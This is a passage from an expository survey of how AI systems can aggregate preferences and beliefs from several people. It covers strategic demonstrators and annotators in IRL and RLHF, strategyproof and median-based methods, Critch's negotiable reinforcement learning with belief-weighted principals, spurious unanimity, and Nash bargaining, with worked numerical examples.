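One of the two people was strategic and had reward weights of (0.9, 1, 0). The researchers wrote a program to find this person's best trajectory, given the trajectory of an honest partner. It aimed for feature counts of

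2 × the counts the strategic person wants from the robot − the partner's counts

This is Farah's formula for two people. It works here because maximum-entropy IRL matches the average features of the pooled demonstrations. The program weighed closeness to this target against the reward the person would give up during the demonstration.

The strategic person did best by behaving honestly when their partner's weights were (1, 0, 0), but did better by misrepresenting their preferences when the partner's weights were (0, 0, 1). A likely reason is that the first partner also liked the first feature, so the pooled reward already suited the strategic person fairly well, whereas the second partner cared only about a feature that the strategic person ignored. Two partners in one small grid are too few to show that this holds generally.

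Some voting rules are hard to manipulate in practice because it takes too long to calculate a lie that would help the voter. A second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, December 2020), proved that methods that match features lack this protection, because the time needed to find the best false demonstration grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. However, the calculation requires the other people's demonstrations, which a real person might have to guess.

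### Making a false demonstration costly

Both papers propose that people demonstrate their preferences by doing things that matter to them. For example, someone who heats their bedroom to 30 degrees has to sleep in it, which gives them a reason not to exaggerate how warm they like it.

The July paper studies this in a bandit setting, a standard model in which a player repeatedly picks from the same set of options. N people share control of a robot, with M options to pick from. Each person knows what every option is worth to them, and each person's values add up to 1. The robot decides whose turn it is and sees which option they pick, but not how much they value it. Eventually the robot picks an option itself.

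Suppose each person makes T choices and the robot then makes one. Every false choice costs a person at least Δ, the gap between their best and second-best options. The most they can gain is the value of their favourite, R\*, if their lies lead the robot to pick it. A truthful strategy is therefore always better than one that picks the favourite less than a share γ of the time, provided that

T > R\* / ((1 − γ) × Δ)

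Eleven choices are enough to ensure that someone who values their favourite at 0.5 and the next option at 0.4 won't gain by lying in more than half of them. The robot can then count each person's most frequent choice as their vote and pick the option with the most votes. If T is large enough for everybody, nobody gains by lying, even though the voting rule is neither a dictatorship nor limited to two outcomes.

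But the formula assumes the robot acts only once. If it acts a thousand times, the possible gain is a thousand times as large, and by the same argument this person would have to make more than 10,000 choices. A thermostat that learns for a month and then runs for ten years gives its owners a strong incentive to exaggerate during that month.

### Three voters and three options

People have less incentive to lie if lying means giving something up, even in a single choice. Suppose three people vote on three options, each person's values for the options add up to 1, and the robot breaks ties at random. You can gain by lying only if one of the others votes for your second choice and the other votes for your third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to you on average, while a vote for your second choice makes it win. You therefore gain by lying if your second choice is worth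 more than 1/3 to you, which is true for a third of all possible sets of values.

Suppose you also have to live once with the option you vote for, before the robot acts. If you lie, you then lose the difference in value between your first and second choices. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, lying would gain you 0.07 but lose you 0.10, so you would vote honestly. You would still lie if the values were 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, because you would gain 0.09 and lose only 0.03.

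According to the December paper, the cost reduces the share of values for which people can gain by lying from one-third to one-ninth. The July paper gives one-ninth as the share for which the cost removes the incentive to lie, but working out the areas shows that this share is two-ninths, which agrees with the December paper.

### Learning more than people's favourites

Even when people choose honestly, the robot may not learn enough from their choices. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would choose it.

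Fickinger and colleagues' solution is for the robot to carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen the option before. People then gain nothing by repeating a favourite, so they choose options in order of preference. The robot gives an option 1 point each time it is somebody's first choice, 1/2 when it is their second, 1/3 when it is their third, and so on. After M rounds, it picks an option with probability proportional to its points. It may also stop after any round and pick at random with every option equally likely, which happens half the time overall.

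This method's distortion, the worst-case measure that Gölz and colleagues applied to RLHF, grows no faster than √(M log M), where M is the number of options. Going from 10 options to 100 multiplies this bound by about 4.5. The result limits only the rate of growth, so it doesn't show how much people would lose with ten options.

### Collegial mechanisms

The December paper extends the idea from repeated choices to whole trajectories. It calls a mechanism collegial if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. Each person now maximises

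c × reward from their own demonstration + expected reward from the robot's behaviour

(The paper writes β for c, which is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) If all rewards are whole numbers no higher than M, every method is straightforward when c is greater than M, because a false choice loses a person at least c points and the robot's action can't be worth more than M to them. If the rewards aren't whole numbers, c must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one. When the robot acts for many steps, this argument works only if M is the maximum total reward from all the steps.

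In the paper's gridworld, the strategic demonstrator became honest when c was above 100, and total welfare rose significantly.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Pranksters sent it many extreme messages, and within 24 hours they had trained it to make racist comments. The paper argues that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from work accounts, where people face consequences for offensive posts.

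### Who can afford to exaggerate

The same burden doesn't deter everyone equally. The December paper raises this problem for voting systems in which people pay to express stronger preferences, because willingness to pay is a poor measure of utility when some voters are richer than others. Demonstrations that impose a burden have a similar weakness. For example, flatmates might demonstrate their preferences by living with their chosen temperature for a week. A resident who is travelling that week can leave the dial at 30 degrees without any discomfort, but one who works from home can't. If the two swapped preferences, the traveller would still have the advantage, so the method fails the anonymity test.

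People who are nearly indifferent between their two best options also lose little by lying. In the bandit setting, someone who values these at 0.41 and 0.40 might need more than 82 choices before lying in over half of them stopped benefiting them, compared with more than ten for the person with values of 0.5 and 0.4. The designer can't set the right number of choices without already knowing a lot about what people want. A longer demonstration period also leaves everybody living for longer with choices that suit one person at a time.

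Making dishonest behaviour risky can also silence honest people. If Tay had learned from work accounts, it would have received fewer pranks, but also fewer sincere opinions that an employer might dislike.

### Strategic annotators in RLHF

An annotator who deliberately picks the worse of two chatbot answers usually loses nothing by it, so α is close to zero and Gibbard's theorems apply. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. One annotator cares only about detail and another only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. A system that maximises the sum of their rewards picks A, since its total is 1 and B's is 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and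 the system picks B. Her own reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one annotator claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody values, including her. The only answer with this feature is slightly better for her and worthless to everyone else. The system picks that answer, and almost all the available welfare is lost.

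Preventing such lies entirely can also reduce total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, one under which nobody can gain by misreporting, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of annotators. Suppose there are ten annotators, and the system always chooses the first one's favourite answer. She values answer A at 1 and answer B at almost 1, while the other nine value A at almost 0 and B at 1. The system chooses A, which gives a total of about 1, when B would have given nearly 10.

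### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof. It fits a separate reward to each annotator and takes the median weight on each feature, because exaggeration has little effect on a median. If three people want 18, 20 and 22 degrees, the median is 20, and it stays at 20 if the person who wants 22 asks for 30. To allow for estimation errors, the method then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

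Because the estimates are noisy, annotators still have a small incentive to lie. The bound on what an annotator can gain by lying halves each time the number of comparisons per annotator quadruples. But the proof assumes that the system can raise or lower each feature independently. This isn't true of answers A and B, since the system can get more detail only by giving up friendliness.

The welfare guarantee also assumes the median is close to the average when there are many annotators. This fails if a minority cares far more than the majority. For the students reading about a grant, the average is a gain of 1.2 points but the median is a loss of 1, no matter how many students the designer asks.

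### Counting only which side people take

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues find less demanding conditions for honesty. In their model, a system faces many separate choices between two answers. If it settles each one by a vote that counts only which side people take, nobody can gain by exaggerating. Picking a person at random for each choice and following their preference also works, and a single trained model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery. The loss of welfare can be arbitrarily large when a small group cares strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. On real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, the loss was limited.

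Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof if annotators choose without any noise. They assume that the system goes on answering the same two-option questions at random, matching people's answers on average. This is consistent with the example in which A's supporters gained by claiming to prefer C to B, because there the system picked the option with the highest reward out of three. RLHF trains a language model towards high rewards, so the result offers only limited protection against this kind of manipulation.

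Users can exploit the same weakness in public rankings of language models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) predicts that rankings fitted with the Bradley-Terry model, like other pooled fits, are vulnerable to this kind of vote. Voters would first have to work out which anonymous model wrote which answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests switching to rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that always elect a majority winner. Such rules may reduce how often voters can gain by lying, but Gibbard's theorems also apply to them.

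### Rewarding accurate answers

Honesty is easier to encourage when a question has a correct answer that the designer can check later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers workers who report how likely it is that, for example, a road is congested, and who want as much influence as possible over future answers. Suppose the platform gives a worker a weight of 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the truth (1 for congested, 0 for clear), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who thinks congestion is 60% likely can expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting 60%, but 0.6 by reporting 80%.

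Hao and Duan's alternative reduces each worker's weight in proportion to the squared error of their reports. For the same worker, the expected squared error is 0.24 for an honest report of 60% and 0.28 for a report of 80%, so the worker can expect to keep more weight by being honest. They also show that methods that estimate reliability from agreement, such as Dawid–Skene, can reward misreporting, because workers can look reliable by copying the majority.

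This remedy doesn't work for tastes, because no sensor can check whether Ben really prefers 20 degrees. Rawat points to older payment schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that can reward honest subjective answers even when they can't be checked.

### Telling exaggeration from error

Suppose Ana prefers 22 degrees to 20 by one point, with β = 1, and is asked a hundred times to choose between them. If she answers honestly, she picks 22 about 73 times. If she picks it every time, the designer infers a much stronger preference. She may be trying to manipulate the result, or she may be checking her answers and correcting her slips. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting as answering according to a false reward function, partly to avoid distinguishing manipulation from this kind of correction. The definition works in a proof, but a designer who sees only the answers can't apply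 it.

Methods that estimate each person's reliability can make the problem worse. An annotator who exaggerates in the direction of the shared reward looks unusually consistent, so the method gives her a high β and more influence. One who exaggerates in the opposite direction looks careless or perverse, and so does someone who sincerely holds a minority preference.

To test for strategic answers, the designer could run an experiment like the one by Cen and colleagues, telling a random half of the annotators that their answers will shape the system and the other half that they won't. If inconsistent answers come only from slips, the two halves should answer alike. A difference would suggest strategy, though people may also take more care when their answers count. Even with a clear difference, the designer couldn't tell which annotators were exaggerating.

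## Serving people who hold different beliefs

Even if a designer knows exactly what everyone wants and nobody is trying to mislead the machine, people can still disagree about what will happen, and this affects which policies they will accept. A machine's principals are the people or bodies it acts for. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. "Better" here means a higher expected utility, based on each principal's own beliefs.

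### When everyone shares the same beliefs

Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities rests on a theorem from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem requires society's utility to be a weighted sum of individuals' utilities, and the weights may differ if society does not have to treat people alike. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) points out that everybody in this theorem faces the same lotteries, so people may differ in what they want but not in the probabilities they assign.

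The same holds for a machine with two principals, Alice and Bob, who share all their beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises the expected value of

Alice's weight × Alice's utility + Bob's weight × Bob's utility

for some pair of weights. (If one of the weights is zero, the machine also has to use that person's utility to break ties.) The weights stay the same however long the machine runs and whatever it observes.

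### Weights that follow predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, dropped the assumption of shared beliefs, and Critch and Russell developed the result in the same year. They proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, at each step, it chooses the action that maximises the sum over all principals of

starting weight × probability the principal gave to the observations so far × expected utility for the principal

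The probability in the middle is the one the principal would have assigned, before the machine started, to everything the machine has since observed, given the actions it took. The expected utility also depends on that principal's own beliefs, updated on those observations. The machine therefore uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's beliefs to judge what is good for Bob.

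The first two terms together act as a weight that changes over time:

Alice's weight / Bob's weight = (ratio of starting weights) × (probability Alice gave / probability Bob gave)

If Alice's beliefs predict the machine's observations better than Bob's do, her wishes gain influence over what it does. If they share all their beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights on their wishes stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

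Alice and Bob may disagree about how the world responds to the machine's actions or about what its sensors will show. But the theorem makes the strong assumption that they know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be the same. So if Alice and Bob still disagree under the theorem's assumption, they must have started with different priors. If Bob has instead seen something that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn it from him before they settle on a policy. Critch suggests that she might even give up some of her starting weight in exchange.

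### Why the weights shift

In the proof, the machine can choose between two policies at random before it begins, so if two pairs of expected utilities are possible, every pair on the line between them is possible too. The possible pairs therefore form a convex region. At any point on its edge where neither principal can gain without the other losing, some weighted sum of the two expected utilities is at its maximum, and the weights in that sum are the starting weights.

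Next, imagine a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to Alice's starting weight, and suppose nobody sees how it lands. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the machine's goal is her utility; if it lands tails, the world works as Bob believes and the goal is his utility. The machine's expected payoff in this imaginary world equals the weighted sum from the first step, so a policy that is best for a single agent facing the hidden coin is also Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob.

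An agent in that position would use Bayes' rule, raising its probability that the coin had landed heads whenever it observed something that Alice had thought more likely than Bob had. The coin determines both how the world works and whose utility matters, so evidence that Alice is right about the facts also makes her utility more likely to be the right goal.

The coin is a fiction, as Critch notes, and neither principal has to think that facts about the world determine whose wishes should count. He adds that to a person who made decisions this way, updating towards one set of values might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

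### The cake bet

In Critch and Russell's example of the robot that divides a cake, Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0.

If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects

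0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. With weights of r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob, the weighted sum is 30r if Alice gets the whole cake, 20 if they share it and 30(1 − r) if Bob gets it all, whatever the colour.

| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake or splits it | At most 20 | 20 to 30 |
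| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake or splits it | 20 to 30 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

Even at weights of 1/3 and 2/3, where the robot could use the colour to break the tie, one of the two people never gets more than half a cake, so no fixed weight gives both of them 27.

The robot can carry out the bet if the weights can shift. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's figures swap. Any starting weight for Alice between 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same bet.

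The bet is attractive only when the two people disagree strongly. Each must be more than two-thirds sure of winning, because half a cake is worth two-thirds as much as a whole one. If each were only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each, less than the 20 from half a cake, and a robot with equal starting weights would split the cake.

Alice and Bob both like the arrangement because each expects it to increase their own weight. Alice thinks she has a 90% chance of ending up with a weight of 0.9 and a 10% chance of 0.1, which averages 0.82. Bob also expects 0.82 for himself. But their weights always add up to 1, so at least one of them is too optimistic.

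### How fast the weights move

Suppose Ana thinks it will freeze on 60% of winter nights, Ben thinks it will freeze on 40%, and both treat the nights as independent. Every frost multiplies the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and every mild night divides it by 1.5. If it freezes on 7 of the first 10 nights, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.5⁴, or 5.06, so equal starting weights become 0.84 and 0.16. If it goes on freezing at the same rate, Ben soon has almost no weight:

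| Nights | Frosts | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 35 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 |

Ana's forecast of 60% is also wrong, since it freezes on 70% of nights, but her weight still rises because her forecast is closer than Ben's. Much smaller differences eventually have the same effect. If the true rate is 60%, as Ana expects, and Ben expects 55%, his weight falls to about 1% after roughly 900 nights.

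Luck also affects the weights over short periods. If the true rate is 50%, the two forecasts are equally wrong, but Ana has a 17% chance of reaching a weight of 0.84 or more after ten nights. Even if Ben's forecast of 40% is exactly right, she has about a 5% chance of doing so. A machine that makes an important, irreversible decision early may therefore favour the person with the worse forecast. Anyone who assigned zero probability to an event permanently loses all their weight when it happens.

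Predicting the machine's observations is also a narrow kind of accuracy. A principal gains no weight in the machine's decisions by being right about something the machine never observes, and can lose weight by poorly predicting a detail as trivial as the colour of a cake.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) named the framework in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and built a small demonstration. They adapted FrozenLake, a grid world in which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not intend. The agent can see where it is. The researchers computed its policy in advance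 with a standard planning method, using 331 possible values for its weights.

They first ran the agent in a world without slips. It set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned and went to goal 1. Principal 1 had given those eight successes a probability of 1, and Principal 2 had given them 0.8⁸, or 0.17. If the two principals had started with equal weights, Principal 1's weight would by then have been 0.86.

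Next, the agent followed the same policy on slippery ice. Its first move failed, which Principal 1 had considered impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

The researchers also examined how the arrangement would look to the losing principal, who might be tempted to stop cooperating. At each point on the two routes, they ran 100 simulations of what would happen next if that principal's beliefs were true. In the world without slips, Principal 2 would have kept expecting a high reward until the agent turned towards goal 1, when the estimate would have fallen sharply. On slippery ice, Principal 1 would have lost hope after the first move.

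The agent's behaviour in these runs matches the theorem, but one small grid is little evidence of how the method would work elsewhere. The conference published three reviews of the submitted version of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). One reviewer asked for more experiments, especially in an environment where the agent can't observe everything. Another objected to the word "learning", because the agent receives both models of the world in advance and calculates its actions from them.

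The most serious criticism came from a reviewer who called the paper "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often prefer a fairer result even when it is not Pareto-optimal. The reviewer also doubted that people would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. A designer could try to infer these beliefs from behaviour, but might mistake slips for beliefs. If Ben sets the heating low by accident and the designer concludes that he expects mild nights, the policy will give his preferences less weight when it freezes.

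A third reviewer hoped that the method would discourage cheating, because principals gain weight by supplying a model that predicts well. But in the cake example, Alice can gain by misstating her beliefs. Suppose the starting weights are equal and she claims to be only 50% sure that the cake will be red. If it is red, her weight is 0.83 and she still gets the whole cake. If it is green, her weight is 0.36 instead of 0.1, which is enough for the robot to split the cake. By her real beliefs she now expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects 18, less than he would get from always sharing. Critch lists honesty about beliefs and utilities among the unsolved problems.

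### Partners and traders

Economists had already studied similar arrangements for sharing money. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) analysed groups whose members take a risk together and divide the proceeds. For each possible outcome, an efficient division maximises the sum of the members' utilities from their shares, with each utility multiplied by that member's weight and by the probability the member gave to the outcome. For a single observation, this is the same sum as in Critch's theorem.

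Money can be divided more finely than the cake in the example. Suppose Alice and Bob will share £100 whatever colour the cake is, they have equal weights, and each one's utility is the logarithm of their share. The efficient contract then pays Alice £90 and Bob £10 if the cake is red, and the reverse if it is green.

Wilson also asked when such a group can act as if it were one person with a single belief and a single utility function. He connected this to linear contracts, under which each member's share rises in a straight line with the total. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected his main result by showing that when members hold different beliefs, linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary for the group to act as one person.

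In Lawrence Blume and David Easley's model in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), traders can bet on every possible event, the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, and everyone is equally patient. Whatever the traders' attitudes to risk, those whose beliefs are closest to the truth eventually consume everything, as the others' share falls towards zero.

Patience does matter. A trader's long-run prospects depend on

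ln(discount factor) − error of beliefs

where the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the trader's. If the true chance of frost is 60%, a trader who believes 55% has an error of 0.005 per night. This trader would still outlast one with perfect beliefs if their discount factors were 0.99 and 0.98, because the difference in patience is worth 0.010. People with wrong beliefs can also survive if the market doesn't allow them to bet on everything.

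The machine's formula has no term for patience, so patience could not make up for a poor forecast by Ben. The two settings also differ in what people lose. A trader who bets badly loses money but keeps the right to vote. If a machine runs a household or a public service, a principal whose weight in the formula falls loses influence over everything the machine does.

### Agreement that depends on a mistake

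The main objection to the cake bet is that Alice and Bob agree to it only because at least one of them is wrong. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group hopes that foreign goods and people will sweep away the country's backward way of life. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. He claims that an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to fund the bridge, because people's preferences alone don't give an outside observer a reason to build it, and here the two groups' reasons contradict each other.

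Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5. If each is 85% sure he will win, each has an expected utility from fighting of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both prefer to fight. But one of them will die, and their utilities will add up to −4.

The cake bet is less drastic but has the same structure. Whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets 0, whereas sharing gives them a total of 40. If the two colours are in fact equally likely, the bet is worth 15 to each person and sharing is worth 20, so both would be better off sharing.

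People can even agree spuriously about which voting rule to use. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all accept a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it.

Such cases are common in theory. Mongin shows that, under the standard axioms for rational choice, two people will agree spuriously about infinitely many choices if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. For example, suppose Ana puts the chance of frost at 60% and Ben puts it at 55%. Both think frost is more likely than not, so they have no obvious bet to make. But suppose they also agree that a spinner has an 87% chance of stopping on red, whatever the weather. Ana then puts the chance of getting both frost and red at 52%, and Ben puts it at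 48%. If Ana wants the temperature set to 22 degrees and Ben wants 20, both will prefer a policy that sets it to 22 when frost and red occur together, and to 20 otherwise, over a policy that does the reverse.

### Two ways to rule out such bets

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a stricter test for an improvement. Everyone must prefer the new policy, and there must also be a single set of beliefs under which everyone would still prefer it. The reason given is that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would need the probability of red to be at least two-thirds and Bob would need it to be at most one-third, so no single probability suits both. A trade between somebody who prefers cake and somebody who prefers bread would pass.

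Mongin argues that an agreement can be spurious even when people hold the same beliefs. In his second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and dislikes the second, the other group has the opposite view, and both think the bridge is worth it overall. Many ordinary compromises look like this, though, because people often accept the same package for different reasons, and a designer who disregarded all such agreements would have little left to base decisions on.

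Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler take the other approach and respect unanimous indifference only between options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that society's utility must then be a linear combination of people's utilities, and its beliefs a linear combination of their beliefs. If Alice and Bob count equally in both combinations, the machine gives red a probability of 50% and splits the cake.

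This condition avoids a conflict that other economists had found. Mongin and others proved that differences in belief lead to a dictatorship or a contradiction if society must have a single belief and a single utility function and must respect every unanimous preference. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for a more general class of preferences. The machine in Critch's theorem respects every unanimous preference between policies, including the spurious ones, and instead avoids the original conflict by not applying a single belief to everybody's interests.

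Averaging people's beliefs can also mislead when they have different information. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn and see only their own. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, and the question is whether the number of white balls drawn is even. Somebody who has drawn a white ball thinks the chance is only 10%, because the other ball would have to be white as well. If both people report 10%, any average of their beliefs is 10%. But an observer who knows how the experiment works can infer that both balls are white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the condition Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose can require society to go against what everybody would prefer if they pooled their information. In the urn example, the problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers, since each can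 then work out what the other drew. Critch's theorem assumes that people have already learned from each other's beliefs in this way.

### When people accept the bet knowingly

Alice and Bob could reply that nobody has deceived them. Each knows the policy, knows that the other expects the opposite colour, and wants the bet anyway. With a different policy, each would give up something they expect to gain. An outsider who refused to let them bet would be protecting them from their own judgement, but may know no more about the cake than they do.

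Mongin's view allows for this reply. He distinguishes the Pareto principle, which concerns what people prefer, from democratic sovereignty, which concerns what they decide. If citizens unanimously elect a president for conflicting reasons, their decision is still legitimate. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not serious enough to call it into question. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

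The reply is much weaker if the principals never made an agreement. A designer who infers people's utilities and beliefs from their behaviour could calculate a Pareto-optimal policy without asking anyone to approve it. The machine would then place bets on behalf of people who might refuse if they understood the terms, and who would lose influence without knowing why.

Even informed consent has limits. Mongin quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's observation that the law does not let people sell themselves in order to consume more now. An agreement to give up nearly all say over a powerful machine may deserve similar treatment, especially if the machine affects people who never had the chance to accept or refuse it.

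### Whether the result is democratic

The policy passes the unanimity test when the principals adopt it, because there is no other policy they would all prefer. This result depends on their own beliefs. If the cake's colour is really a coin toss, Alice and Bob would both be better off sharing, and they would see this if they knew the true odds.

The rule fails the anonymity test. After ten nights, Ana has a weight of 0.84 and Ben 0.16. If she prefers 22 degrees to 20 by one point, and he prefers 20 to 22 by one point, the controller sets 22. If they swap preferences but keep their forecasts, it sets 20, so Ana gets her way in both cases. If they swapped forecasts as well, Ben would get his way, so the rule does not favour anyone by name. The same was true when Ana had more influence because she made fewer choice errors, but that inequality came from the method of inference, whereas this one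 would remain even if the designer knew everyone's preferences perfectly.

The majority test also fails once the weights have moved far enough. Suppose Chloe now shares both Ben's forecast and his preference for 20 degrees, and all three start with equal weights. After ten nights with seven frosts, Ana has 72% of the weight and Ben and Chloe have 14% each. The controller sets the temperature to 22 degrees, although two of the three residents prefer 20. Six people like Ben would be needed to outvote Ana at that point, and 26 would be needed after twenty nights with fourteen frosts.

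Ana's record is a reason to trust her about frost, but not to give more weight to her liking for warmth. One can defend the result on the grounds that all three accepted the rule in advance, but their acceptance doesn't make her forecast relevant to which temperature the others should have to live with. The machine's formula also has no counterpart to Mill's limit on the votes of the educated. People who have worse information through no fault of their own, because they had less schooling or less access to reliable news, would lose influence over decisions that affect them.

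A designer can separate the two questions by letting accuracy affect only the forecast. The controller could start with the average of Ana's and Ben's forecasts and use Bayes' rule to shift towards the better one, while giving their preferences equal weight throughout. After ten nights it would rely mostly on Ana's forecast and put the chance of frost at 57%. In the cake example, this method always splits the cake in half. Alice and Bob would both prefer the bet, since each expects 27 from it and only 20 from sharing, so a designer who insisted on equal weights would overrule the only two people the robot serves.

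## Setting the starting weights and keeping the agreement

Critch's theorem determines how the weights on Alice and Bob change while the machine runs, but somebody has to choose the weights it starts with. Pareto optimality is no help with this choice. As Critch points out, a machine that serves one player and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal. In the cake example, the robot has five such policies:

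| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice's starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice always gets the cake | 30 | 0 | Above 0.95 |
| Alice gets it if it is red, they share if it is green | 29 | 18 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Alice gets it if it is red, Bob if it is green | 27 | 27 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| They share if it is red, Bob gets it if it is green | 18 | 29 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Bob always gets the cake | 0 | 30 | Below 0.05 |

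The robot can also choose at random between two neighbouring rows, which gives any pair of values on the line between them. Alice and Bob have to agree on one of these outcomes and then set the starting weight to match.

### What each gets if the talks fail

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. In the standard theory of bargaining, Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, measures everything from this point. His solution is the outcome that maximises

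(Alice's value − her fallback) × (Bob's value − his fallback)

If neither gets anything when the talks fail, the products for the five policies are 0, 522, 729, 522 and 0, so they choose (27, 27). Now suppose Alice could secure 28 on her own. She would refuse 27 and accept only (30, 0) or (29, 18). Their products are 2 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 18 = 18, so they choose (29, 18).

Nash derived the product from four conditions:

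- Efficiency: the parties don't settle on one outcome if another is better for both.
- Symmetry: if the situation is the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- Scale: multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the outcome.
- Independence: if the parties would choose an outcome from a long list, they also choose it from any shorter list that includes it.

The case where Alice can secure 28 shows how the proof works. The policy (29, 18) gives gains of 1 and 18. The scale condition lets us divide Bob's gains by 18, so this policy becomes (1, 1). The policy that always favours Alice becomes (2, 0), and the best Bob can do without driving Alice away is (0, 1.25). No available pair of gains now adds up to more than 2, so the available pairs all fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which the total is at most 2. Symmetry and efficiency require (1, 1) in that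 larger set. Since (1, 1) is also one of the available pairs, independence requires it when the choice is limited to those pairs.

The scale condition helps a designer who infers utilities from behaviour. When the designer wrongly thought Emil was careless, Emil's inferred preferences came out four times too large and dominated the sum. The same error doesn't change Nash's solution, because multiplying Emil's gains by four multiplies every product by four.

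Nash also assumed that both parties are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. The symmetry condition represents this equal skill. It doesn't imply that the parties have equal needs or equal claims.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

The independence condition is the most disputed of the four. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with the requirement that a person not end up with less when their options improve, meaning that they could now get more whatever level the other person demands. This leads to a different solution, which gives both people the same fraction of the most they could gain without pushing the other below their fallback.

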